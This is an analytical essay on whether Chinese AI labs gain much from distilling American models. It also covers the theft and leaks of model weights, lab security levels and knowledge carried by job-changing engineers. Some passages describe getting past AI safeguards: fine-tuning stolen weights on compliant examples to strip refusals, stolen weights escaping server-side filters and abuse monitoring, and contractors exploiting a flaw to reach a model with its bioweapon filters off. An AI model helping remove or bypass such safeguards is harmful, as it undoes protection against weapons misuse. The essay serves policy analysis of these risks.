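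We can estimate from these volumes how much text a developer could have collected, but not how much its model improved. One reason is that a single training example may take many exchanges. An agent that repairs a program may send 50 requests before it finishes, and at that rate 13 million exchanges would yield 260,000 completed tasks. Developers also discard much of their material, as DeepSeek did with R1's wrong or unreadable solutions.

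Some of the traffic may have had nothing to do with training. The resellers mix requests from many customers, and the three agencies report that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. This may have saved MiniMax's engineers time, but it is different from teaching MiniMax's model to program.

The value of a token also depends on what it contains. Worked solutions teach a student model more than grades or bare answers do, and later solutions to a familiar kind of problem probably add less than early ones. The reported volumes leave out transcripts that developers bought and anything the laboratories failed to detect, so the true volume could be much higher, but the gain would still be uncertain.

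### The core of a strategy, or a way to get started?

The three agencies take the strongest position. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy. They also write that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, and that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. They may be right about the cost, but a figure for a training run normally also omits the research behind it, so the $5.6 million would understate the cost of DeepSeek's model even if the company had never distilled anything.

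CNAS bases its argument on the developers' behavior. These are skilled, well-funded companies in a highly competitive market, and they have put considerable effort into getting access to American models. CNAS writes that if this effort weren't helping them, it would be "a remarkable strategic error". This is a good argument that distillation is worth more than it costs, but it doesn't establish how much more. A company that spends $2 million on Claude's answers to avoid paying human experts $10 million has made a sensible decision, even if the experts would have given it an equally good model.

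CNAS offers three further pieces of evidence. First, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai has urged Chinese companies to end "their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation is widespread. Second, Epoch AI compared public student models and found real improvements on particular tests. Third, American developers buy training data from companies such as Scale AI, which hire experts to write it. China has few such companies, so its developers may be getting similar data from American models instead.

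Lambert puts the gain much lower, since he sees distillation mainly as a way to get started in a new field and thinks its contribution is shrinking. His example of such a field is CritPt, a set of physics problems on which American models are far ahead. A typical fine-tuning set has around a million prompts, and he thinks writing good prompts is now often harder than getting good answers to them. He also thinks DeepSeek made too few grading requests for them to have had much effect, though they might have helped it start its own grading model or run a small experiment.

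Beren Millidge, who agrees with Lambert about reinforcement learning, argues that the large jumps in ability come from applying it to a model's own attempts, where answers from another model are of little use. The model does need to solve a few problems at the start, or it has no successes to learn from. Distilled examples are a cheap way to reach that point, but a developer can also let the model try each problem many times and fine-tune it on the correct attempts. DeepSeek had already trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to start from. This worked, though the result was less efficient and somewhat odd. According to Millidge, the harder part is building varied practice tasks and scoring rules that a model cannot exploit, which developers have to do themselves.

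Millidge also describes American laboratories as distilling from humans, because they pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese developers use models instead because it is cheaper, but he thinks they could hire equally good experts in China if they had to.

Interconnected, a different technology blog from Lambert's Interconnects, reached a similar view in mid-2026 after its author visited most of China's leading laboratories. One team said it had tried Chinese data suppliers and found the quality poor. Interconnected concludes that some laboratories distill because they are short of good data, and that losing access would be "a temporary setback". It argues that a data industry is not hard to build and would appear if the laboratories were willing to pay for it.

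CNAS and Interconnected agree that China lacks a strong data industry but disagree about how long it would take to build one. Distillation would be a convenience if that took three months, but over three years it could account for much of the Chinese laboratories' ability to keep up, even if the data itself is ordinary.

Interconnected's explanation is harder to accept now that Anthropic has accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign of all and has also named Xiaomi. Interconnected expected distillation to be concentrated in independent laboratories like DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, because a laboratory inside a large technology company can use its parent's data. If those accusations are correct, even plenty of data from shopping or smartphones does not replace what a frontier model can provide.

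Part of the disagreement arises because some people ask how much distilled data went into a model, while others ask how much worse the model would be without it. The agencies could be right that the six companies use distillation at every stage of training, and Millidge could still be right that they would do almost as well with a substitute. Policy depends mostly on the second question, since a successful ban on distillation would force developers to look for substitutes.

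### Who benefits from which answer

Anthropic loses business if rivals can copy its models cheaply, and it has long supported US controls on the export of advanced chips. In its February post, it cites distillation to defend those controls. Some observers take the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories as a sign that the controls have failed, but Anthropic replies that the progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The strength of this reply depends on the evidence that distillation has contributed a great deal to that progress.

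Anthropic also has a reason to play down how much rivals gain from distillation. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked how well a frontier laboratory can defend its lead. A company in that position may want the government's protection, but it has little reason to tell investors that competitors can reproduce its product. Critics also point out that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from illegal libraries to train its models (Fortune, 2026).

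The agencies are part of a government that had accused Moonshot of theft two months before they published their advisory. American companies are also divided. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter asking policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorized data collection. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed it. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers of every kind, Hugging Face distributes open-weight models, and Meta announced in August that it had used distillation throughout the training of its new open-weight model, Muse Glimmer. According to Caixin Global, OpenAI and Anthropic were the main advocates of the government's investigation.

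The skeptics have practical experience with distillation and a motive to defend it. Lambert worked on Olmo 3, which used other models' outputs, and broad restrictions on distillation would make such work harder. Millidge says his company, Zyphra, distills from other models for the same reasons as the Chinese laboratories.

### Checking the claims against the calendar

The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled from 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, R1's base model. Release dates offer a simple test of this claim, because a model cannot learn from one that does not exist yet. The table compares the release dates of most of those models with those of DeepSeek's own, as recorded by Epoch AI.

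| Date | American model on the agencies' list | DeepSeek release |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | |
| December 2024 | | V3 |
| January 2025 | | R1 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | V3, updated |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | R1, updated |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | V3.1 |
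| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | |
| December 2025 | | V3.2 |

The two remaining entries are "GPT-4 Mini", which may be GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, and "GPT-4 Nano", which is probably GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025. If so, only three of the 12 models came out before the original R1. Three others, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after the period when the agencies say the distillation took place.

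The list makes more sense if "R1 and V3" includes the later updates. DeepSeek could have used all 12 models for V3.2, although the agencies' dates would still be wrong. But the list does little to explain the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. GPT-4o could have supplied questions, general knowledge or examples of good writing, but R1 could hardly have learned its mathematical reasoning by copying a model that did far worse on the AIME. OpenAI's o1, the obvious model to learn reasoning from at the time, is not on the list.

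This does not clear DeepSeek, since the agencies may have evidence they did not publish, and OpenAI's complaints about the company go back to early 2025. But the errors in the dates suggest that particular teachers were not matched to particular students very carefully. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download, so training on its outputs is not evidence of getting around access restrictions.

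The agencies claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had made a similar accusation in July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. Xian wrote that Fable became public on July 1 and Kimi K3 on July 15, and mocked the idea that Moonshot had trained a new frontier model in 15 days. Lambert also concludes from the timing that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, though it could help later models.

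The window was probably longer than 15 days. Interconnected was already discussing US export controls on Fable around June. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", published in October 2026 by Lawfare, a legal publication, reported that the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12 and that they returned on July 1. If Fable 5 was one of them, as the matching date suggests, a rival could have collected its answers more than a month before Kimi K3 appeared.

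A month is too short to train a frontier model from scratch, but it may be long enough to add new examples to the last stages of training. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took nine of the 56 days that the Allen Institute needed for Olmo 3, and MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day. Anthropic's September report describes one distillation campaign that involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class and says that Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, so somebody probably did distill from Fable. Moonshot may well have used such data for Kimi K3, as the agencies claim, and still have gained very little from it, as Lambert believes. It is much less plausible that most of Kimi K3's ability came from Fable 5.

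### How much computing power does distillation save?

One way to measure the gain is by how much more computing power a developer would need to reach the same level without distillation. If a student model does as well as an ordinary model that took four times as much computation to train, distillation has cut the computation needed by a factor of four.

In Epoch AI's evidence, the gain from distillation varies widely from test to test. On the science test GPQA, DeepSeek's student models matched ordinary models trained with several times as much pre-training computation. On the mathematics test MATH, they matched models trained with hundreds of times as much or more. Such a large gain in one subject is weak evidence of a model's general ability, so Epoch AI also looked at OpenAI's "mini" models. GPT-5 mini may have several times fewer weights than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers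 preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time. Olmo 3's sixfold reduction in training data is another clue.

Epoch AI's essay combines these clues into a tentative guess that distillation could reduce the computation a developer needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. The clues concern different quantities (computation, weights and training tokens), and nobody knows exactly how to convert one into another. None of them comes from the models in the accusations.

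In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, combined, so distillation would need to provide a more than tenfold saving to make up the difference. If a frontier laboratory can use 100 units of computation on a model and a follower can use 10, a fourfold saving makes the follower's 10 units equivalent to 40. This closes a large part of the gap but leaves the follower well behind. Frontier laboratories also distill their own models, a practice Anthropic calls routine, and if they save computation in the same way, the gap closes by less.

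The follower may also make savings that this calculation leaves out. A developer that generates training data with its own model has to use its own chips, while one that collects Claude's answers relies on chips in American data centers. CNAS considers this an important benefit for Chinese developers, who have trouble buying advanced chips. But distillation has not freed followers from doing research, since MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computation for experiments than for final training, according to Epoch AI.

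### The capability lag

If distillation helps followers keep up, its effect might show up in the capability lag, the time between a frontier model reaching a level of ability and a follower's model reaching it. Epoch AI measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

A follower's lag is how much earlier a frontier model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level in November 2025 with 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind.

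Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14. Epoch AI later compared open-weight models from any country with closed models. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 4 months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

SCSP's October 2026 report has more recent scores, 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 158.2 on April 23, less than three months before Kimi K3 came out. GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 157.7 on March 5, and if that counts as the same level, the lag is a little over four months. The difference between the two OpenAI scores is far smaller than the uncertainty in either, and Epoch AI revises its scores as new test results come in. Three to four months is therefore a reasonable estimate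 of Kimi K3's lag, but it is too rough to show that Chinese developers are catching up faster than before.

A short lag also doesn't show how followers caught up. Besides distillation, they can buy more chips, hire good researchers, read published work or build on open-weight models. Epoch AI suspects that the lag has stayed fairly steady because the ratio of American to Chinese computing power has not changed much. A steady lag would also be expected if followers depended on distillation, because they would advance a few months after each better teacher model came out.

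Changes in the American lead don't show how much rivals gained from distillation. According to SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's data, the lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 when R1 appeared in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date most of the alleged campaigns to mid-2025 or later, so the lead was at its narrowest before most of them began. But it might have grown even more without them.

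CNAS looked at which abilities Chinese models have, but the results don't show how much those models gained from distillation. Chinese models come close to American models in programming and science but do worse on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. That could be because programming and science are easier to distill, or because Chinese companies concentrate on skills that customers pay for.

### An experiment that could measure the gain

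In the direct test CNAS describes, a researcher would train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, under otherwise identical conditions, and compare the results. Outsiders don't have the starting model or its developer's private data, and several American companies each hold only part of the record of what the developer extracted. Two frontier training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

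Whoever runs the test must also decide what, if anything, replaces the distilled data. If the second model gets no replacement, the test measures how much the data contributed. If it gets solutions by human experts, solutions it found itself, or answers from an open-weight teacher, the test measures how much a developer would lose by switching to that source. If Millidge's argument is right, the difference between the models should be large in the first case and small in the others.

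Researchers could afford a smaller version of this experiment. Olmo 3 is fully open, so they could fine-tune several copies of the same base model and vary only the source of the examples. At the Allen Institute's prices, nine days of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning cost about $440,000, so four copies would cost less than $2 million. Each copy would need the full course of reinforcement learning, because Lambert and Millidge both expect it to reduce the initial advantage from distilled examples. The result would be for a model with 32 billion weights and might not hold for a much larger one. CNAS still thinks such controlled experiments could provide useful reference points.

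Anthropic's release decisions may provide another test. It has kept Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview from the general public and has seen no attempts to distill them. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, they should take longer to match abilities that only the Mythos models have than abilities that publicly available models also have. Even a clear delay would be hard to interpret, though, because the withheld abilities may also have taken the most computing power to produce.

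## What changes when the model weights themselves get out?

A rival who steals a model's weights skips the training that makes the gain from distillation hard to measure. Outsiders cannot observe how a spy agency uses a stolen model, but some developers publish their weights, and those releases are the best available evidence of what others can do with them. A large recent example is Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights that the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026.

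### Running, changing and copying a model

Far more people can run a model like Inkling than can train one, because pre-training takes vastly more chips. At full precision, Inkling needs about 2 terabytes of memory, which takes 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026). A version that stores each weight with fewer digits needs 600 gigabytes, which eight H200s can hold. Unsloth, another company, published a version 86 percent smaller than the original that kept about 74 percent of the accuracy by one measure.

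Four widely used programs could run Inkling on the day it came out. Someone who stole the weights of a closed model might take longer to get it running, because the weights are of little use without the code that describes how the model's layers fit together. The thief would have to steal that code too, or reconstruct it.

Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model. As a demonstration, Thinking Machines had Inkling fine-tune itself to write without the letter "e". The model wrote the training program, ran it and tested the result in about 27 minutes. The job ran on the company's own fine-tuning service, but someone with the weights and enough chips can do the same kind of work in private. Someone who wanted help with a weapon could train the model on examples of complying with dangerous requests.

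Such training targets the safeguards inside the weights, which are the model's learned tendency to refuse certain requests. Models differ considerably in these safeguards even before anyone modifies them. On FORTRESS, a test of requests related to weapons and violence, Inkling scored 78 percent, compared with 36 percent for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and 96 percent for Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5. Thinking Machines is still studying how fine-tuning affects Inkling's safety.

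A closed model also has safeguards outside the weights, such as filters that block questions about biological weapons and staff who look for abuse and close accounts. These stay on the developer's servers when the weights are stolen, so the thief does not need to defeat them. The developer would then have no oversight of how the thief used the model, as ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) points out.

The weights also make a better teacher than an API, because whoever holds them gets the full probabilities and the whole chain of thought, and no laboratory can limit the number of questions or close the account. Hugging Face recommends Inkling as a teacher for smaller models, using a method called GOLD that matches the models' probabilities even when they divide text into different tokens.

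### What the file leaves out

The weights do not contain a readable copy of the training data. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* describes the company's data in general terms, as trillions of tokens from public sources, outside suppliers and its own models. Someone trying to assemble the same collection would learn little from that description or from the weights.

The design of the model is easier to recover. In his notes on Inkling, Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical guides to language models, explains that he could see in its published configuration that the model rescales the numbers representing each token before processing them. Thinking Machines writes that Inkling's division into specialized subnetworks largely follows DeepSeek-V3, another open-weight model. So an open release can pass on some know-how, although DeepSeek also described its design in a paper.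 But the file contains only the choices the team kept. An outsider can copy Inkling's unusual way of keeping track of word order without finding out which alternatives the team tried or how much worse they were.

A rival therefore cannot build the next generation from the stolen weights alone. It can continue training the stolen model, distill it, or use it to write code and grade answers, all of which would help. But to build a larger successor, it would still need its own data, a training recipe and the chips for a new pre-training run. Other companies' models are only months behind the frontier, so a company that only ran the stolen model might lose most of its advantage within half a year. But an attacker who needs one dangerous ability once could do a great deal of harm in that time.

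### Two leaks

In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers whose applications it approved. On March 3, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and it spread quickly online, CyberScoop reported. The link led to a torrent, in which downloaders share parts of a file with each other, so there is no central copy to delete. By the next day, someone was running the smallest version in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*. A high-end gaming card has roughly that much.

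Researchers at Stanford soon announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, but they held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called it ironic that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers kept to Meta's rules. It still predicted that openness would do more good than harm.

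The second leak involved a model from the French developer Mistral. Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded an unknown model to Hugging Face, according to Gao (2024), in *[Miqu-1–70b] Where does Miqu come from?*. The Decoder reported that early testers found it as good as or better than Mistral's strongest open-weight model on most tests, and that on one test only GPT-4 beat it. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had released a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had built that model on Llama 2, LLaMA's open-weight successor. A watermark can help a developer trace a leak, but it does not stop anyone from running the leaked file.

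Both leaks began with copies that the developer had given to outsiders, and neither involved the strongest model of its day. They are good evidence of how fast a file can spread once it is public, but not of how well a laboratory can guard weights it never hands out or how much damage a more dangerous model would do.

No theft or leak of a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026 appears to have become public. This is only mildly reassuring, because a government that stole weights would have good reason to keep quiet. Some less serious security failures have become public. Fortune reported that in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code, but not the weights of the model behind it. The next month, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at its data suppliers had exploited a flaw to get an API key. For about two weeks,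 the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took any weights and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

Anthropic could act that quickly because it still controlled the machines running Mythos Preview. Once it cancels a key, the user keeps only the answers already received. A copy of the weights works without any contact with the developer, and anyone who has one can make more copies, rename them or fine-tune them until they behave differently. A court can order a company to delete its copy, but neither the court nor the developer knows everyone else who has one.

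### How closely does an open release resemble a leak?

An open release and a public leak both make a model's weights available to anyone, and nobody can undo either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a July 2026 statement for the company that open-weight models may carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones because their release can't be undone and because developers find it very difficult to add safeguards to them or monitor their use.

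Lawful businesses would probably use a leaked model less widely than an openly released one. Few established companies would risk building a product on a stolen model. Inkling, which was released openly, has an Apache 2.0 license, as the programmer Simon Willison notes on his weblog, so a company can build a product on it without hiding where it came from. It also has documentation and working software.

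In another respect, open releases understate the danger of a theft. Developers choose which models to publish and can test them first. Thinking Machines, for example, paid outside testers to check Inkling for help with weapons and cyberattacks. A thief would presumably steal the strongest model, perhaps one its developer had judged too dangerous to sell. The lack of a catastrophe after hundreds of open releases is therefore weak evidence of what would follow the theft of such a model.

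Unlike a user of 4chan, a spy agency would gain most by keeping the file to itself, so the number of holders might rise only from one to two. Criminals and small groups would gain nothing unless the agency passed the file on or lost it. This kind of theft matters mainly for competition between states, which is Amodei's first concern. He argues that the most dangerous model may be one that an authoritarian government keeps secret for its military and police, a use that doesn't depend on anyone publishing the weights.

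People also disagree about whether wide access to a model is bad on balance. An open letter that many technology companies signed that month argued that open weights help developers build safeguards and help defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he says an attacker might soon be able to make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while a defense would take years even in the best case. He prefers mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and does not want a ban on open-weight models. The tests would help with a planned release, but they could at most help a laboratory prepare for theft by showing how much it has to protect.

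### Lawful training on an open student

Open release can also spread distilled abilities beyond the developer that first copied them. If a developer distills a closed model against the provider's terms and publishes the student's weights, a third company can train on the student's outputs. That company never agreed to the provider's terms and has no account for the provider to close. It may not know, or be able to find out, what the student learned from.

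Something close to this may have happened with Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that in the final phase of training, Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5 from China's Moonshot. According to Raschka's notes, the company used this data in the first step after pre-training, when it fine-tuned Inkling on examples written by open-weight teacher models. Moonshot had released the weights of its finished Kimi model for researchers and developers to "explore, refine, and deploy" (*Kimi K2.5*, 2026).

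The earlier step, from Claude to Kimi K2.5, is much less certain. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic named Moonshot again in September 2026. Neither accusation shows that Claude's answers were used to train Kimi K2.5 specifically. The timing would allow it, since Anthropic first reported the campaign in February 2026, the same month as Moonshot's paper on the model.

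Even if they did, Inkling probably owes little to Claude. Thinking Machines pre-trained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. According to Raschka, most of the computation after that went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at problems. The company's own test results also suggest that Inkling is more than a copy of its teacher:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Inkling | Claude Fable 5 |
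|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 87.9 | 87.2 | 92.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 50.7 | 54.3 | 80.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (working on a computer's command line) | 51.3 | 63.8 | 84.6 |
| FORTRESS (refusing harmful requests) | 54.1 | 78.0 | 96.0 |

Inkling matches Kimi K2.5 in science and is well ahead of it at command-line tasks. It is also much better at refusing harmful requests, so it did not simply inherit its teacher's weak safeguards. Each further student in the chain learns only part of what its teacher could do, and its developers add their own training. This therefore spreads some of a closed model's abilities to companies that the model's provider cannot reach, and Inkling's license lets other developers extend the chain.

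### Why a laboratory can lock up weights but not answers

Customers pay for a model's answers and don't need its weights, so a laboratory can sell those answers while keeping the weights on a few guarded machines. OpenAI told VentureBeat that it offers outsiders its most capable models through an API so that the weights and source code "remain controlled".

The size of the file also makes the weights harder to steal. Suppose a group of machines writes 10,000 tokens per second for customers, or about 40 kilobytes of text. If the laboratory caps all outgoing data at that rate, a thief who took over the entire connection would need 19 months to send out a 2-terabyte file, or almost six months for a 600-gigabyte version. The cap would do nothing to stop distillation, because the distiller wants the text that the machines send to customers.

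The cap would not stop someone from walking out with the weights on a disk, and a laboratory needs a working copy in every data center that serves customers. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says that some developers also still keep weights on researchers' own computers, though this should become rarer. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied the wider problem in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, an American research institute that often works on national security. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's security firm.

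Their report defines five security levels by which attackers a laboratory could probably stop. Level 1 is enough against amateurs, and level 2 against professionals who go after easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and ordinary insiders. Level 4 could withstand most routine operations by the leading state hackers, and level 5 could withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

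The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026, that OpenAI and Anthropic are at level 3 or just below it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, covers the report and Anthropic's objection that RAND assessed it without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had conceded much the same in an August risk report, where it called sophisticated insiders and state hackers who use previously unknown software flaws "out of scope" for its current protections. It also wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, had good enough security for its most capable models. So the dispute is mostly about whether Anthropic fully meets level 3, and nobody involved puts either company at level 4.

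Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the laboratories could do much more on security and that the government should require it. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, they have begun to recruit for this work, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA. Stronger security may also slow down researchers who lose direct access to the weights. A laboratory bears the effects of that delay itself, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people, so it has reason to spend less on security than the public would want.

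In July 2026, RAND extended the scale to research ideas, training methods and design know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal these and again proposes five levels of security. But a laboratory cannot keep its know-how in one guarded place, as it can with its weights, and RAND notes that some know-how can get out through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen.

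## What do employees carry to a new employer?

When a researcher joins a competitor, nobody records what she tells her new colleagues. Economists who study other industries have the same problem, and many have used patents to trace ideas.

### Following ideas through patents

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to an invention for a number of years in exchange for publishing how it works. Applicants in the United States must cite any relevant earlier inventions they know of, and the examiner can add others. Each patent also names its inventors and usually the company that owns it. If an engineer is named on a patent owned by firm A in 1984 and on one owned by firm B in 1987, she probably changed jobs in between. If firm B cites her work at firm A more often after she arrives than it did before, her move may have helped spread those ideas to firm B.

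Citations are an imperfect trace of knowledge. In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal (2010) point out that applicants add some citations for legal reasons, such as avoiding a lawsuit, and that examiners add many more, possibly to patents the inventor never saw. A citation also doesn't show how an idea reached someone. A doctoral student who cites her adviser's papers may have learned the ideas in them through conversation. Still, earlier research found that citations match actual flows of knowledge quite well in large samples.

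The method also misses people who stop filing patents, such as an engineer who becomes a manager at her new firm and spends her time teaching others. Citations cannot capture an AI recruit's warning that a certain kind of training run always fails, because a patent describes something that worked.

Researchers also have to allow for coincidence. Chip firms in Silicon Valley would often cite each other even if their engineers never met, because so many chip patents come from there. Researchers usually account for this by pairing each patent they study with a control patent from the same technical field and about the same date. If a link between two firms appears more often among the studied patents than among the controls, the mix of patents in the field cannot explain the difference.

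Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, studied citations to important semiconductor patents. They found that knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley, and that engineers in these regions tended to move often between local firms. According to research that Singh and Agrawal quote, electronics firms in the valley lost an average of more than 35 percent of their employees per year during the 1970s, and some small firms lost as many as 59 percent. Job moves are a plausible reason why ideas circulated there. But regions differ in many ways, and engineers who can change jobs easily may also talk more freely with each other.

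### Hiring from across the Pacific

If knowledge stays in a region because engineers do, a distant firm should be able to get it by hiring them. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, tested this on 28 engineers who had filed patents for American chip firms and later filed more in South Korea or Taiwan. They counted how many of the 572 citations in the engineers' 82 later patents were to each engineer's former employer, and compared the result with control patents. The engineers cited their old firms significantly more often than chance would predict. They also cited other firms from their old region somewhat more often, but that difference could be due to chance.

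Samsung shows what such engineers could do. The company entered the memory chip business in 1983 with no experience. NEC, Toshiba, Texas Instruments and Intel all refused its requests for licenses. Micron, a start-up that needed money, licensed its chip designs to Samsung but was very reluctant to reveal know-how that would help it develop later chips. Samsung therefore opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley and staffed it with experienced engineers, many of them ethnic Koreans, from firms such as IBM and Intel. Competitors predicted that Samsung could not produce a 64K memory chip within three years. The laboratory had mastered the design and the production process six months after Samsung announced its entry. Ten months later it had its own design for the next generation, reportedly better than Micron's.

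By 1989, 14 of Samsung's 36 development team leaders had worked abroad. When Hyundai tried to hire two of Samsung's key engineers, Samsung's chairman asked the President of South Korea to step in, and both engineers went back. Some junior engineers did move to Hyundai and LG and took Samsung's most advanced technology with them.

But hiring was only part of Samsung's effort. Korean chip firms signed 101 licensing agreements between 1983 and 1988, makers of production equipment taught them manufacturing methods, and Samsung spent 12.6 percent of its sales on research in 1987. Song and colleagues explain the importance of this research in terms of absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to recognize, take in and use outside knowledge, which grows with what the firm already knows. A company that hires an excellent engineer but gives her no equipment or competent colleagues will get little from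 her. Samsung is also a famous success, and a history of firms that hired similar people and failed would be just as informative.

*Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003), a companion study of engineers who left American firms for foreign ones, found that hiring was more likely to transfer knowledge when the new firm was less tied to its own past technology, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already did, and when she worked outside the firm's core business. A firm with a long record in one technology tends to keep building on it, and a newcomer with different ideas has trouble changing its direction. Moves within the United States and moves abroad transferred knowledge about equally well.

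The leading AI laboratories build similar systems, so a researcher who moves between two of them brings expertise similar to what her new employer already has. She also usually works on its core product. By the standards of this study, both are poor conditions for the new employer to learn from her. A laboratory that is new to a technique, as Samsung was new to memory chips, should learn more from the same hire.

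### Who uses a recruit's ideas?

An engineer who keeps citing her old firm's patents after changing jobs has clearly brought her own knowledge with her, but her new colleagues may have learned none of it. Singh and Agrawal tried to separate the new hire's use of her own knowledge from her colleagues' use of it. They paired 3,976 patents from the 1980s, each with a single inventor who later moved to another firm, with control patents from the same year and technical field whose inventors had not moved. They then counted how often the hiring firm cited both patents in each pair before and after the move.

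Before the move, the hiring firm made 1.4 citations per year for every 100 of the recruits' patents, and afterwards it made 4.0. For the control patents, the rate went from 0.5 to 0.6. These rates are low because they count only one firm's citations of each patent. Hiring firms cited their future recruits' patents almost three times as often as the controls even before the move, presumably because firms recruit people whose work interests them. Comparing only the years after the move, when the ratio was more than six, would therefore overstate the effect of hiring. Singh and Agrawal instead compared the change for the recruits' patents with the change for the controls. After further adjustments, such as for the age of each patent, they estimated that hiring was associated with a 202 percent increase in the firm's citations of a recruit's earlier patents, or roughly a tripling.

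The hiring firms' citations had begun to rise slightly in the two years before the move, so the firms might already have been turning toward the recruit's field. To check this, the researchers built a second sample of 2,543 pairs, this time also matching the patents on earlier citations and the inventors on experience. The early rise disappeared, the jump at the time of the move remained, and the estimated effect was slightly larger. The table breaks this estimate down by who made the additional citations.

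| Who cited the recruit's earlier patents | Additional citations per year, per 100 patents | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| The recruit, alone or in a team | 1.35 | 46% |
| Colleagues who had previously shared a patent with the recruit | 0.66 | 22% |
| Everyone else at the new firm | 0.95 | 32% |
| Total | 2.96 | 100% |

Nearly half of the increase came from recruits building on their own inventions, and only a third came from people who had never worked with those recruits.

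Singh and Agrawal found that, for at least eight years, a recruit accounted for more than a third of her new firm's citations of her earlier work. Her share fell only slightly, although they had expected it to shrink quickly as her knowledge spread through the firm.

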